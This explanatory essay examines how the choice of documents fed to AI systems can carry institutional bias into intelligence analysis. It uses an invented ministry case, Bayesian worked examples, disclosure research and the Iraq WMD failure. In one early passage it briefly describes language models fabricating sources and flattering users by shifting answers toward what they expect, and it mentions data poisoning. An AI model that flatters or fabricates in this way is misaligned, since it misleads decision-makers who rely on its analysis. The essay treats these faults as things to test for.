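# How the Selection of Inputs Carries Institutional Bias into AI-Assisted Analysis

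## What input selection is and where it meets AI-assisted analysis

Input selection is any decision, deliberate or not, about which documents or data reach an analyst or an AI system. Every analysis involves some selection, since nobody can read everything. It introduces institutional bias when the people choosing the documents already expect a certain answer and that expectation affects what they choose. An AI system can then reason correctly about every page it receives and still produce a well-written, cited analysis that confirms what those people expected.

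In an invented case, a defence ministry expects a neighbouring country to attack within the month. Officials pick twelve reports they find credible from sixty recent ones on the neighbour's army, give them to an AI system and ask for an assessment. The twelve describe tanks moving towards the border, fuel depots filling up, a field hospital under construction and a general's angry speech. The other forty-eight include reports that the army has sent conscripts home for the harvest, has booked trains to take the tanks back, and holds an exercise in the same valley every autumn. The officials thought some of these doubtful and the rest irrelevant. The system cites all twelve reports accurately and concludes that an attack is likely, which the minister takes as independent confirmation of the ministry's view.

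If all sixty reports are true, the assessment contains no false statement about the neighbour's army, and "likely" is a fair conclusion for anyone who has only those twelve reports and doesn't know how the officials chose them. But the officials already had a high prior for an attack (a prior is the probability a person or institution gives to a claim before seeing the evidence), and that prior influenced which reports they found credible. Their selection rule, the stated or implicit rule that determines which available items go forward, was "pass on what we find credible". So the ministry has counted one expectation twice, first as its own view and then as the system's finding. How much the twelve reports should change a careful reader's view depends on how the officials picked them, and probability theory can make that dependence exact.

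The officials can reasonably favour reports that fit everything else the ministry knows, because those reports are more likely to be true than ones that conflict with it. A ministry that gave every rumour equal weight would do worse. But this only justifies using fit to judge whether a report is true. It doesn't justify the minister in treating the system's answer as fresh evidence, or the officials in dropping the report on harvest leave if they considered it irrelevant without ever doubting it. Many selection rules are harmless, such as dropping duplicates or reports about a different army. A rule biases the analysis when an item's chance of being included depends on which conclusion it supports.

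### Four faults that are easy to confuse

A minister who later learns that no attack was coming knows only that the assessment was wrong. Any of four faults could have made it wrong:

1. False inputs. One of the twelve reports is a forgery, or an agent lied to the officer who wrote it. The system repeats the error accurately.
2. Selected but true inputs. Each report is correct, and the set as a whole misrepresents what the ministry had in its files.
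3. Fabrication, which AI researchers often call hallucination. The language model, the part of the system that writes the text, produces a thirteenth report that does not exist, or attributes to a real report something that is not in it.
4. Flattery, or sycophancy. The model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to want, so that officials who write "we believe an attack is coming" get a more alarming assessment than the same documents would otherwise have produced.

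Each fault needs its own check. A clerk can catch fabrication by comparing every cited claim with its source document. Catching false inputs takes more work, because someone has to go back to the agent, the photograph or the intercepted call. The ministry can test for flattery by giving the AI the same twelve reports with a neutral question, or with a question from someone who expects peace, and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

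The assessment in the invented case passes all of these checks. The citations match, the reports are true, and the conclusion is the same whoever asks, because the twelve reports do point towards an attack. To find the fault, someone has to look at the forty-eight reports that were left out, which appear nowhere in the system or its four pages. Unlike the other faults on the list, a selection fault can occur when the model does nothing wrong, and a better model working from the same twelve reports would not necessarily remove it.

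AI researchers call an answer faithful if it follows from the supplied documents, whether or not those documents are representative. Faithfulness is worth having, and it rules out fabrication, but American law sets a higher standard for intelligence. According to the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, Congress drew on the findings of the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction when it passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations and "based on all sources of available intelligence". The formal Analytic Standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 grew out of that provision. The ministry's assessment would be entirely faithful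 but would not meet the requirement to use all available sources.

A remedy for one fault may also worsen another. In April 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, held a conference on AI in intelligence work, where speakers worried about adversaries poisoning the data that AI systems use. According to SCSP's summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, experts recommended small language models trained on narrow, vetted datasets, which would detect such manipulation before it reached a policymaker. Vetting is a sensible answer to false inputs, but it is also a selection rule. If the people doing the vetting share the institution's expectation, the vetted set could contain fewer false inputs but be more one-sided.

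### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. When it answers, it draws on the patterns left by training and on the text that the user or the surrounding software supplies, which engineers call the prompt or the context. A classified report from last Tuesday is not in the training data, so it can affect the answer only if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a tool that can fetch it.

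The officials in the invented case loaded their documents by hand. An organisation with millions of documents will more often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents from a collection and a language model answers from them. In the simplest version, a user types a question and the software searches the retrieval corpus, the collection of documents available to it, for the few passages that best match the question. It places those passages in the prompt beside the question, and the model writes an answer from them, usually citing each one. In more elaborate versions, the model writes its own search queries and searches several times before it answers. RAG is attractive because answers can be based on recent and private documents and readers can look up each claim.

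RAG still involves input selection, but spreads it across several steps. People decide which offices' files go into the corpus, how far back they go and whether to translate the foreign ones. The search software then picks a few passages from the corpus, and the wording of the question affects which ones it picks. "What signs are there that the neighbour is preparing to attack?" will tend to retrieve reports of tanks and fuel, while "What is the neighbour's army doing this autumn?" is more likely to retrieve reports of harvest leave. The ministry could therefore receive much the same lopsided assessment even if no official had set a single report aside.

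This problem is worse with intelligence material than it would be at, say, a company's help desk. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, says that generative AI works best with ample and reliable data, whereas the information on any issue worth an intelligence analyst's time is incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory. The article quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." The officials' choice of twelve reports out of sixty matters far more when the reports contradict one another than when they all agree.

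### The intelligence cycle

In *AI and expertise*, Martin (a counterintelligence analyst's pseudonym) defines intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. A minister, for example, cannot stand at the border and count tanks. Selection therefore matters a great deal in this field, because the person who has to decide usually cannot see what the service left out.

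The intelligence cycle is the standard description of how a service does this work. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps, and an archived CIA page, also called *The Intelligence Cycle*, describes some of them in more detail.

- Tasking, which the CIA calls planning and direction. Officers take on a question, list what they know about it and what they need to find out, and discuss how to get it.
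- Collection. They gather material openly, for instance from foreign newspapers, and covertly, from secret sources.
- Processing. They turn the material into reports that others can use, such as a translated document or a written description of a satellite photograph.
- Analysis. Analysts work out how the information fits together, what is happening and why, what might happen next and what it means for national interests.
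- Delivery, or dissemination. The written analysis goes to a policymaker, "the same policymaker who started the cycle".

Two things on this list bear on AI. First, a system that works on text often receives information only after someone has processed it, so a photograph of a vehicle park arrives as a written description. Second, the process is a loop. The CIA's *1997 Factbook on Intelligence* (1997) calls planning and direction both the beginning and the end of the cycle, because finished intelligence generates new requirements, and adds that the whole process depends on guidance from public officials. Officials should provide that guidance, since a service that chose its own questions would be accountable to nobody. But their expectations can then influence what is collected and reported. An official who fears an attack asks about one, collectors look for signs of it, and the resulting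 report prompts a more pointed question.

The cycle has some correction built in. *How the IC Works*, the US intelligence community's official description of itself, says that analysts are good at spotting gaps and use them to request further collection. It also lists evaluation as a stage. An analyst who noticed that the ministry had no reporting on army leave could ask for some, but this depends on someone looking for what is missing. Practitioners have also complained for years that real work is messier than the diagram. Stages overlap, and raw reports sometimes go straight from collection to an official without analysis.

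### How far US intelligence analysis now uses AI

In May 2024, the CIA was publicly cautious about generative AI. Fortune (2024) described a tool that ran only on unclassified material from public or commercial sources. It wrote annotated summaries and let analysts ask a chatbot follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, would not say whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. "It's still early days," he said, and he stressed that analysts must be able to show with certainty where their information comes from. That requirement covers the documents an answer cites, but not documents the system never received.

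Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that two years later, on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis told the SCSP conference that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in its history. The projects covered areas such as data processing and language translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

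Accounts of the report differ. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved in the writing, though it later softens this to "may be". The Decoder, relaying Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". The cautious reading is that AI produced the text and that the extent of human editing is not public. Even if no human was involved in the writing, somebody presumably set the task and gave the system access to some material. Neither Defense One nor Semafor reports what that material was or who chose it, and those facts matter more for input selection than who wrote the sentences.

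Ellis also said the agency will build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. Semafor reports that all the platforms will have them within two years. According to Defense One, these assistants will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and triage material and flag trends for people to review. Ellis said the assistants will not do analysts' thinking for them. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

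These jobs relate to selection in different ways. An assistant that drafts key judgments depends on what it receives, like the system in the invented case. One that triages incoming material applies a selection rule itself, and the analyst downstream sees the results. Comparing a draft with tradecraft standards is probably a safeguard for some standards, since software can check whether the draft describes its sources or states its uncertainty. But software could not check whether the draft met the requirement to use all available sources unless it could also search what the draft left out. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive who spoke at the same conference, named completeness, along with scalability, as the true measure of success for AI in this work.

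By the summer the agency's leaders were describing AI as part of ordinary business. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) spoke on 30 June of "our widespread adoption of AI" and of a "data sprint" to standardise the agency's data and integrate its holdings, but he also said that "only people can decide which path to follow". MeriTalk reported that Ellis said on 8 September that the CIA was already giving officers advanced AI models and expected to find more uses for them as it paired them with real-world data. Integrating the agency's holdings should help with one part of the problem, because a search can then find reports held in another office's files. The search will still return only a few passages at a time, from reports that someone decided to write and file.

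## Why sound reasoning over selected evidence can mislead

The ministry's twelve reports pointed towards an attack, and the AI system reached the conclusion that follows from them. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a belief, tells us how far the minister should have moved on reading it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.75, for example, is odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

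*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 should leave the odds unchanged. Suppose the neighbour's fuel depots fill up in 60% of the months when an attack follows and in 30% of all other months. A report of full depots then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who put the odds of an attack at 1 to 3 (a probability of 0.25) should raise them to 2 to 3 (0.4).

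The difficulty is in deciding what the evidence was. The minister did not simply learn that twelve alarming reports exist. The minister learned that officials, choosing from a larger pile by some rule, passed on those twelve. So the ratio the minister needs is:

*P(these items passed on under this selection rule, if the claim is true) ÷ P(these items passed on under this selection rule, if the claim is false)*

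Here P stands for "the probability of". If the officials had drawn twelve reports at random, this ratio would equal the one for the reports alone, because the draw would not depend on what the reports said. The two ratios differ when the choice depends on content. If the officials forward only reports of military preparation, and their files contain a dozen of those in any month, war or peace, the minister will see twelve alarming reports whatever the neighbour intends. The ratio is then close to 1, and the twelve reports provide almost no evidence about whether an attack is coming, though any one of them, drawn at random, would have been a reason to worry.

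### Ten reports out of twenty

This example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose twenty reports, each from a separate source, bear on the claim that the neighbour will attack. Each report supports the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. A supporting report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and an opposing one has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, so one of each cancels out exactly. Ten reports support the claim and ten oppose it. A selector passes on eight supporting reports and two opposing ones to a reader who starts at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1.

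A naive reader treats the ten reports as if no others existed. The two opposing reports cancel two of the supporting ones and leave six, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the sixth power, or 11.39. The odds become 11.39 to 1, and the probability is 11.39 ÷ 12.39, or about 0.92.

A second reader knows that the selection rule is to send eight supporting reports and two opposing ones whenever the pool allows it. From such a set, this reader can infer only that between eight and eighteen of the twenty reports in the pool supported the claim. The binomial formula, which treats the reports as independent, gives that range a probability of 0.978 if the claim is true and 0.584 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.978 ÷ 0.584 = 1.68, and the probability that the claim is true is 1.68 ÷ 2.68, or about 0.63.

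Someone who reads all twenty reports has ten ratios of 1.5 and ten of 0.67. They multiply to 1, and the probability stays at 0.5.

The second reader has corrected for the bias. Over many cases like this one, claims to which such a reader assigns a probability of 0.63 will be true 63% of the time. But the correction doesn't recover what was in the ten missing reports, which is why this reader's estimate is still above 0.5.

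The size of the pool matters as much as the selection rule. If only ten reports had existed, the selector could not have left any out, and 0.92 would be the right answer. In a pool of thirty, at least eight supporting reports are almost certain to turn up if the claim is true, and about 96% likely to if it is false. The same set should therefore bring the reader's probability that the claim is true to only 0.51.

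Under some selection rules, the ten reports are evidence against the claim. Suppose the selector always sends the ten reports most favourable to it. If two of those ten oppose the claim, the selector must have run out of supporting reports, so the pool held exactly eight of them and twelve opposing ones. After the eight supporting reports cancel eight of the opposing ones, four opposing reports remain. The likelihood ratio is 0.67⁴, or about 0.20, and the probability of the claim falls to 0.16.

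| What the reader receives, and how | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 0.5 | Probability, starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight for and two against, drawn by lot from the twenty | 11.39 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Eight for and two against, sent whenever the pool allows it | 1.68 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Eight for and two against, the ten most favourable reports | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| All twenty reports, ten for and ten against | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

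The last column is for a decision-maker who already expects an attack, with a prior of 0.7, or odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33 to 1. The decision-maker receives an assessment that puts the probability at 0.92, calculated naively from a neutral starting point, and treats it as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11.39. The new odds are 2.33 × 11.39 = 26.6 to 1, a probability of 26.6 ÷ 27.6, or about 0.96. The chance of no attack has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.04. Reading all twenty reports would have left the decision-maker at 0.7.

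### Using the same expectation twice

It can still be reasonable to screen reports by how well they fit with what one already believes. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives an example. A friend in Berkeley says she saw a coyote walk past her house, and the listener believes her because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If the same friend says she saw a polar bear, the listener assumes she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. The post questions whether confirmation bias can be separated from normal reasoning at all.

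An example with invented figures shows why the listener is right. Suppose a coyote passes the house on one evening in a hundred and a polar bear on one in a billion. The friend reports any animal that passes, but also wrongly reports each kind on one evening in ten thousand. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, which raises the odds that a coyote passed to about 100 to 1, but the odds that a polar bear passed to only 1 to 100,000. The listener has used the prior once, as Bayes' rule requires, and has reached opposite conclusions about two reports of equal weight.

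The mistake comes afterwards, if the listener discards the polar bear reports, keeps the coyote reports, and then cites the ones kept as new evidence that Berkeley has coyotes and no polar bears. The listener chose those reports because they fit what he or she already expected. The same applies to the ministry's officials. Even if they judged every report correctly, the slant of the reports they kept partly reflects their prior, so a minister who shares that prior and treats those reports as new evidence for it counts the prior twice.

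Discarding doubtful reports also loses more evidence than it seems to. If an opposing report from the example has an even chance of being worthless, and worthless reports fall equally on both sides, its likelihood ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82 instead of 0.67. The report is weaker but still counts against the claim. Ten independent reports like that would together cut the odds of the claim to less than a seventh of what they were. An official who sets each one aside as "too doubtful to pass on" loses all of that evidence, even though each decision is defensible. A sound analysis judges the reliability of the source and the truth of the claim together, and gives a doubtful report less weight rather than none.

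*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models people who use their prior twice in this way, which the paper calls "double updating". In the model, either A or B is true, and people receive signals that point to A, point to B or are ambiguous. Someone with a poor memory for ambiguity interprets each ambiguous signal according to their current belief, remembers only the interpretation, and later treats the signal as if it had been clear.

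In their numerical example, A is true and a clear signal is right two times in three. One person starts with a probability of 3/4 for A and another with 1/4. Both see the same sequence of three clear signals for A, one for B and three ambiguous ones. The first person ends at 96/97 and the second at 1/7. The ambiguous signals carry no information in this model, and the second person would have reached 4/7 by ignoring them. But because the second person doubted A, they counted the ambiguous signals as evidence for B. Fryer and colleagues prove that if enough of the signals are ambiguous, two such people can become permanently and almost completely certain of opposite things.

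Fryer and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which more than 600 people read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty, rated each summary as evidence for or against, and gave their own opinion before and after. People whose prior beliefs were at opposite extremes differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in how they rated the same summary. More than half of the participants moved further from the average opinion on at least one of the two topics, though the overall shift towards extreme opinions was clearer for climate change than for the death penalty. Fryer and colleagues admit that no such experiment can rule out Bayesian reasoning altogether, since a person could hold wider beliefs that would justify their reading of the evidence.

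Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018) used a task closer to intelligence work in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*. They told 255 people about two nations that had each tested six missiles, one with a single success and the other with four. In the scenario, another missile then detonates successfully, but nobody knows who launched it. Participants were asked whether they would revise their estimate of each nation's skill. The detonation should raise both estimates a little, since either nation could have launched the missile. Among those not first asked who launched it, 35% raised only their estimate of the stronger nation, as though they knew it was responsible.

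People judged the likely source reasonably well, but then treated it as certain in the next step of their reasoning. When the researchers asked a separate group how likely each nation was to have fired, the average answer for the stronger one was 78%, against a correct figure of 80%. Asking that question first did not significantly change how many people went on to credit the stronger nation alone.

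Another 12.5% of participants raised both estimates but raised the stronger nation's more, which Dewitt and colleagues count as double updating. Some of these participants may have been right, because for someone who starts with no view about either nation's skill, the correct increases for these records are about 3.0 percentage points for the stronger nation and 2.4 for the weaker.

### Several reports with one origin

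The worked example also assumed that the twenty reports came from twenty separate sources. Reports often share an origin, as when one agent speaks to three services and each files its own account. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of such reports is a mistake even if nobody has selected which reports to include.

The general rule for combining two reports is to multiply the ratio for one by the ratio for the other *given that the reader already has the first*. If the second report merely copies the first, it would agree whether or not the claim is true, so its ratio is 1 and it adds nothing. Five copies of a report with a ratio of 1.5 should therefore take a reader from 0.5 to 0.6. A reader who treats them as five independent reports multiplies the five ratios together, gets 7.6, and ends at 0.88. Reports that partly overlap, such as those from two agents who read the same newspaper, fall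 somewhere in between. *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) describes earlier experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which participants tended to count correlated signals twice.

Selection can make this worse. An official who sensibly prefers corroborated reports will favour copies over a single account from a separate source, because copies always agree. An assessment also shares an origin with the reports it summarises. If the decision-maker in the example had reached 0.7 by reading some of the same cables the AI system later received, the move to 0.96 would also count those cables twice.

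### Why scepticism does not force everything into the open

An economist might object that readers can guard against selected evidence. A sensible reader who knows that a sender favours one conclusion will ask why anything is missing, and a sender who expects that question will do better to disclose everything. Two papers from 1981 formalized this argument.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are and cannot lie, but may be vague. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". Buyers can work out the number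 from any vague statement, so the seller might as well state it. Economists call this unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. The same reasoning applies to the twenty reports. A reader who knows that there are twenty, and that the sender wants to support the claim, can allow for what is missing. If eight supporting reports and two opposing ones arrive, the reader assumes that the other ten all oppose the claim and puts its probability at 0.16. A sender who actually holds ten supporting reports would do better to send the remaining two. The reader then arrives at the correct probability, 0.5, even if the sender withholds most of the opposing reports.

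The argument also holds when the reader doesn't have time for everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. A minister with time for only ten reports could reason the same way, provided the minister knew there were twenty.

The argument fails when that proviso doesn't hold. Milgrom notes that his full-disclosure result in effect lets the buyer check the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves aside the case in which the amount of information is uncertain. Grossman likewise assumes that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. If they are unsure of that, the seller's silence could be innocent, because he may not have counted them.

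In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. According to Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, Dye's paper and later work by Jung and Kwon model a sender who may or may not have a piece of evidence. The sender discloses the evidence only if it is good enough, and otherwise stays silent and looks like someone who has nothing to disclose.

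The apple example shows how much a seller can hide. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the seller has counted the apples only half the time, and a seller who hasn't counted cannot prove it. Buyers who hear nothing must average over sellers who haven't counted, who have 50 apples on average, and sellers who have counted and are hiding a low number. The result is a cut-off of about 41. Sellers who know they have fewer say nothing, and buyers treat silence as worth 41 apples, so a seller who knows the box is empty still gets the price of 41. If buyers are 90% sure that the seller has counted, the cut-off falls to about 24, and it reaches zero only when they are certain.

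Gao extends the analysis to large datasets of unknown size, from which a sender can drop any observations. The sender's best plan is to trim the data until they look like the complete dataset that a better state of the world would have produced. Full disclosure returns only as the reader's uncertainty about the amount of data disappears. Until then, honest senders who hold little data or whose data are favourable lose out. They disclose everything, but the reader discounts it because a small complete dataset looks the same as a large trimmed one.

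Including a few unfavourable items does not prove that a selection is complete either. Jiang (2022), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a new hedge fund that traded privately before opening to outside investors, who do not know when the private trading began. The manager can cut off the start of the record but cannot delete individual weeks. In equilibrium, where the manager and investors each respond as well as they can to the other, the manager sometimes leaves in early losses that could have been cut. Investors still cannot rule out worse losses before those. The two opposing reports in the set of ten give similarly limited assurance that the set is complete.

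The ministry is a harder case than any of these models cover, because the officials think they are removing bad reports and so feel no pressure to disclose them. In Grossman's model, the seller knows what is in the box and wants a high price, and the buyer knows the seller's motive. The minister shares the officials' expectation and has no particular reason to assume that the missing reports point the other way. Even a suspicious minister would need some estimate of what the officials left out. Milgrom suggests that models like his could show how well an adversary system, in which opposed parties each present evidence, informs the decision-maker, but he does not work out that case.

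### How people handle evidence they are not shown

This arithmetic would matter less if people roughly allowed for selection without being told to. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether they do in a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If the guess was "above", the computer then showed every remaining number over 100, adding random low ones only if there were fewer than three high ones. If the guess was "below", it did the reverse.

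The participants knew the rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. The correction was also easy. After a guess of "above", any number that stayed hidden had to be 50, 70 or 90, so hidden numbers averaged 70. In one round, a participant started with 150 and then saw 110, 150 and 110. Those four numbers average 130, but counting the two hidden ones as 70 each lowers the estimate to 110, which happened to be the true answer. A control group had the same information with nothing hidden, because the screen displayed "70" or "130" in place of each missing number. The median answer in that round was 110 in the control group and 120 among participants who had to allow for the hidden numbers themselves.

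Enke scored each answer from 0, for full correction, to 1, for averaging only the visible numbers. Hiding some of the numbers raised scores by 0.4 to 0.6. Across the main version and two variants, 150 of the 224 participants usually gave answers that were not even approximately rational. Of these, 51 (23% of all participants) ignored the hidden numbers completely or almost completely. Many of the others were inconsistent from round to round but also tended to neglect the hidden numbers. In the control group, 80% usually gave exactly the right answer.

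Most of these people could do the calculation: almost 80% answered correctly when asked directly for the average of a batch of numbers that were all above 100, or all below it. Enke concludes that many of them never thought of the hidden numbers, and further versions of the experiment support this. When the computer hid numbers at random, so that there was no selection to correct for, a similar share still averaged only the numbers they could see. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the median neglect score from 0.5 to 0.1 and the average from 0.5 to 0.3. The median fell to zero when the arithmetic was simpler, with either fewer distinct values to add up or only two draws instead of six, even though correcting for the hidden numbers was no easier. Enke's explanation is that people who are busy calculating have less attention left for what is missing.

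Telling participants after each round what the true answer was and what they would have earned did not help. Disagreement did not help either. In an earlier version of the study, participants saw the estimates of two other people who had received the same selected numbers, and most participants kept their own estimates.

Analysts in a ministry have some advantages over Enke's participants and some disadvantages. They are trained and can ask for more material, which the participants could not do. But the participants knew the exact selection rule, the exact number of hidden items and the range of values those items could take, and few readers of an intelligence assessment know any of these. Professional experience may not offer much protection. Barron and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer in which both experts and novices failed to allow for investment companies advertising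 only their best-performing funds.

Barron and colleagues found the same neglect when people learned from the results of others' choices. Participants in their laboratory experiment saw one of three scores that together determined a project's success, then decided whether to invest. They could look up records of how earlier projects had turned out, but only for projects that somebody had chosen to fund. Participants relied heavily on those records and became too optimistic. When the researchers replaced one of every three human players with a computer that chose without bias, the naive players did worse, because better choices made the funded projects even less like the rest. The bias disappeared when participants could see the score that had led the earlier investor to fund a past project.

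## Selection across the intelligence cycle: Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2003

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the most authoritative kind of assessment they produce, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, held 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of Pentagon and CIA investigators that then searched the country, concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and found no evidence of mobile biological plants. In 2004 President George W. Bush set up the WMD Commission, often called Silberman-Robb after its chairmen. According to its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the agencies were "dead wrong in almost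 all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

In the Iraq case, many people made selections at different stages, often without knowing what others had left out, whereas in the invented ministry a few officials made one selection from one pile. The commission found no sign that the agencies had deliberately distorted the evidence.

The agencies also had good reasons to start with a strong suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. They had estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, and in the mid-1990s Iraq admitted to 30,165. The WMD Commission blamed analysts for letting their supposition harden until it determined how they treated new evidence, not for holding it in the first place.

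### Tasking: which questions the agencies asked

Collectors, who recruit agents and run satellites and listening posts, work from requirements that tell them what to look for. The WMD Commission found that many of the requirements on Iraq were meant to confirm what analysts already believed. In the late 1990s, for example, the agencies concentrated on Iraq's purchasing networks. Much of the equipment for making chemical and biological weapons also has civilian uses, so a search for suspicious purchases would have found some whether or not Iraq had a weapons programme.

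Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, argues in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010) that policymakers' choice of questions can bias intelligence even when analysts answer each one fairly. His main example is the Bush administration's repeated requests for any links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. An intelligence service can investigate only a small fraction of the questions open to it, so repeated requests on one subject produce a lot of material on that subject. The policymaker sees all this material and thinks "there really must be something there", forgetting that policymakers' own interest produced it.

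*Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019), an article in the CIA's journal, describes how senators from both parties requested the NIE before a vote on authorising war. CIA director George Tenet thought that existing papers already covered the subject but ordered the work on 12 September 2002, and the agencies delivered the estimate on 1 October. To meet the deadline, analysts copied large parts of it from twelve earlier publications. One analyst later told Senate staff that they could hardly argue with text they had already written.

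However, the rush probably explains little of the failure. The WMD Commission found that the agencies had made most of the fundamental errors and passed them on to policymakers well before the NIE. In their hurry, the agencies repeated those errors in the NIE, when a fresh look at the evidence might have caught some of them.

### Collection: whom the agencies believed and where they looked

Several human sources told US intelligence before the war that Iraq had no such weapons left. One said Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be tantamount to suicide in the Middle East. Collectors tended to treat such statements as disinformation, and they disparaged or did not pursue people who might have offered a different view. The WMD Commission called this "tunnel vision". As a result, any later count of the reports for and against Iraqi weapons partly reflected what the collectors had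 been willing to believe.

Satellite photographs led to a less obvious error. From 2001 to 2002 the United States more than doubled the imagery it collected of suspected weapons sites, and began regularly photographing ammunition depots it had previously covered only occasionally or not at all. Analysts did not know how much coverage had grown, so when they saw more pictures of what looked like movements of chemical munitions, they concluded that Iraq had become more active. Such imagery was the main basis for the NIE's judgment that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the previous year.

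Suppose lorries stand outside a depot on one day in ten. Twenty photographs a year will show them about twice, and fifty will show them about five times, although nothing at the depot has changed. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the number of sightings by the number of photographs, but not if they see only the pictures with lorries in them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, concluded after the war that the Iraqi movements had probably been ordinary maintenance and supply.

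### Processing: how Curveball's reports travelled

Nearly all the evidence for the mobile biological plants came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed on his information through the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Germans would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence branch circulated almost 100 of his reports.

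The DIA did not try to establish whether he was telling the truth. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that validating a source was the analysts' job. CIA analysts did check that his story was detailed, technically feasible and consistent with other intelligence, but a well-informed liar could have passed those checks. The checks also relied on the analysts' prior beliefs about Iraq. Analysts gave his reports undue weight because the reports matched those beliefs, and then treated the same reports as strong new evidence for them. Fryer and colleagues modelled this double use of a prior.

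Curveball's reports circulated more widely than the doubts about him. In May 2000 an American official who met him noticed that he seemed hungover and was surprised that he spoke excellent English, since the foreign service had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images of one site showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile plants used. Analysts discounted this evidence and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive satellites. The CIA's weapons analysts knew about most of these problems, but the agency did not share its operational messages about him with analysts elsewhere.

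In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the intelligence service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. At a meeting in December, the division's officers argued that nobody should rely on him. A CIA weapons analyst argued the opposite just as strongly, and the official who had called the meeting wrote a summary that played down the doubts. The WMD Commission observed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officers put it in writing and as it rose through the hierarchy.

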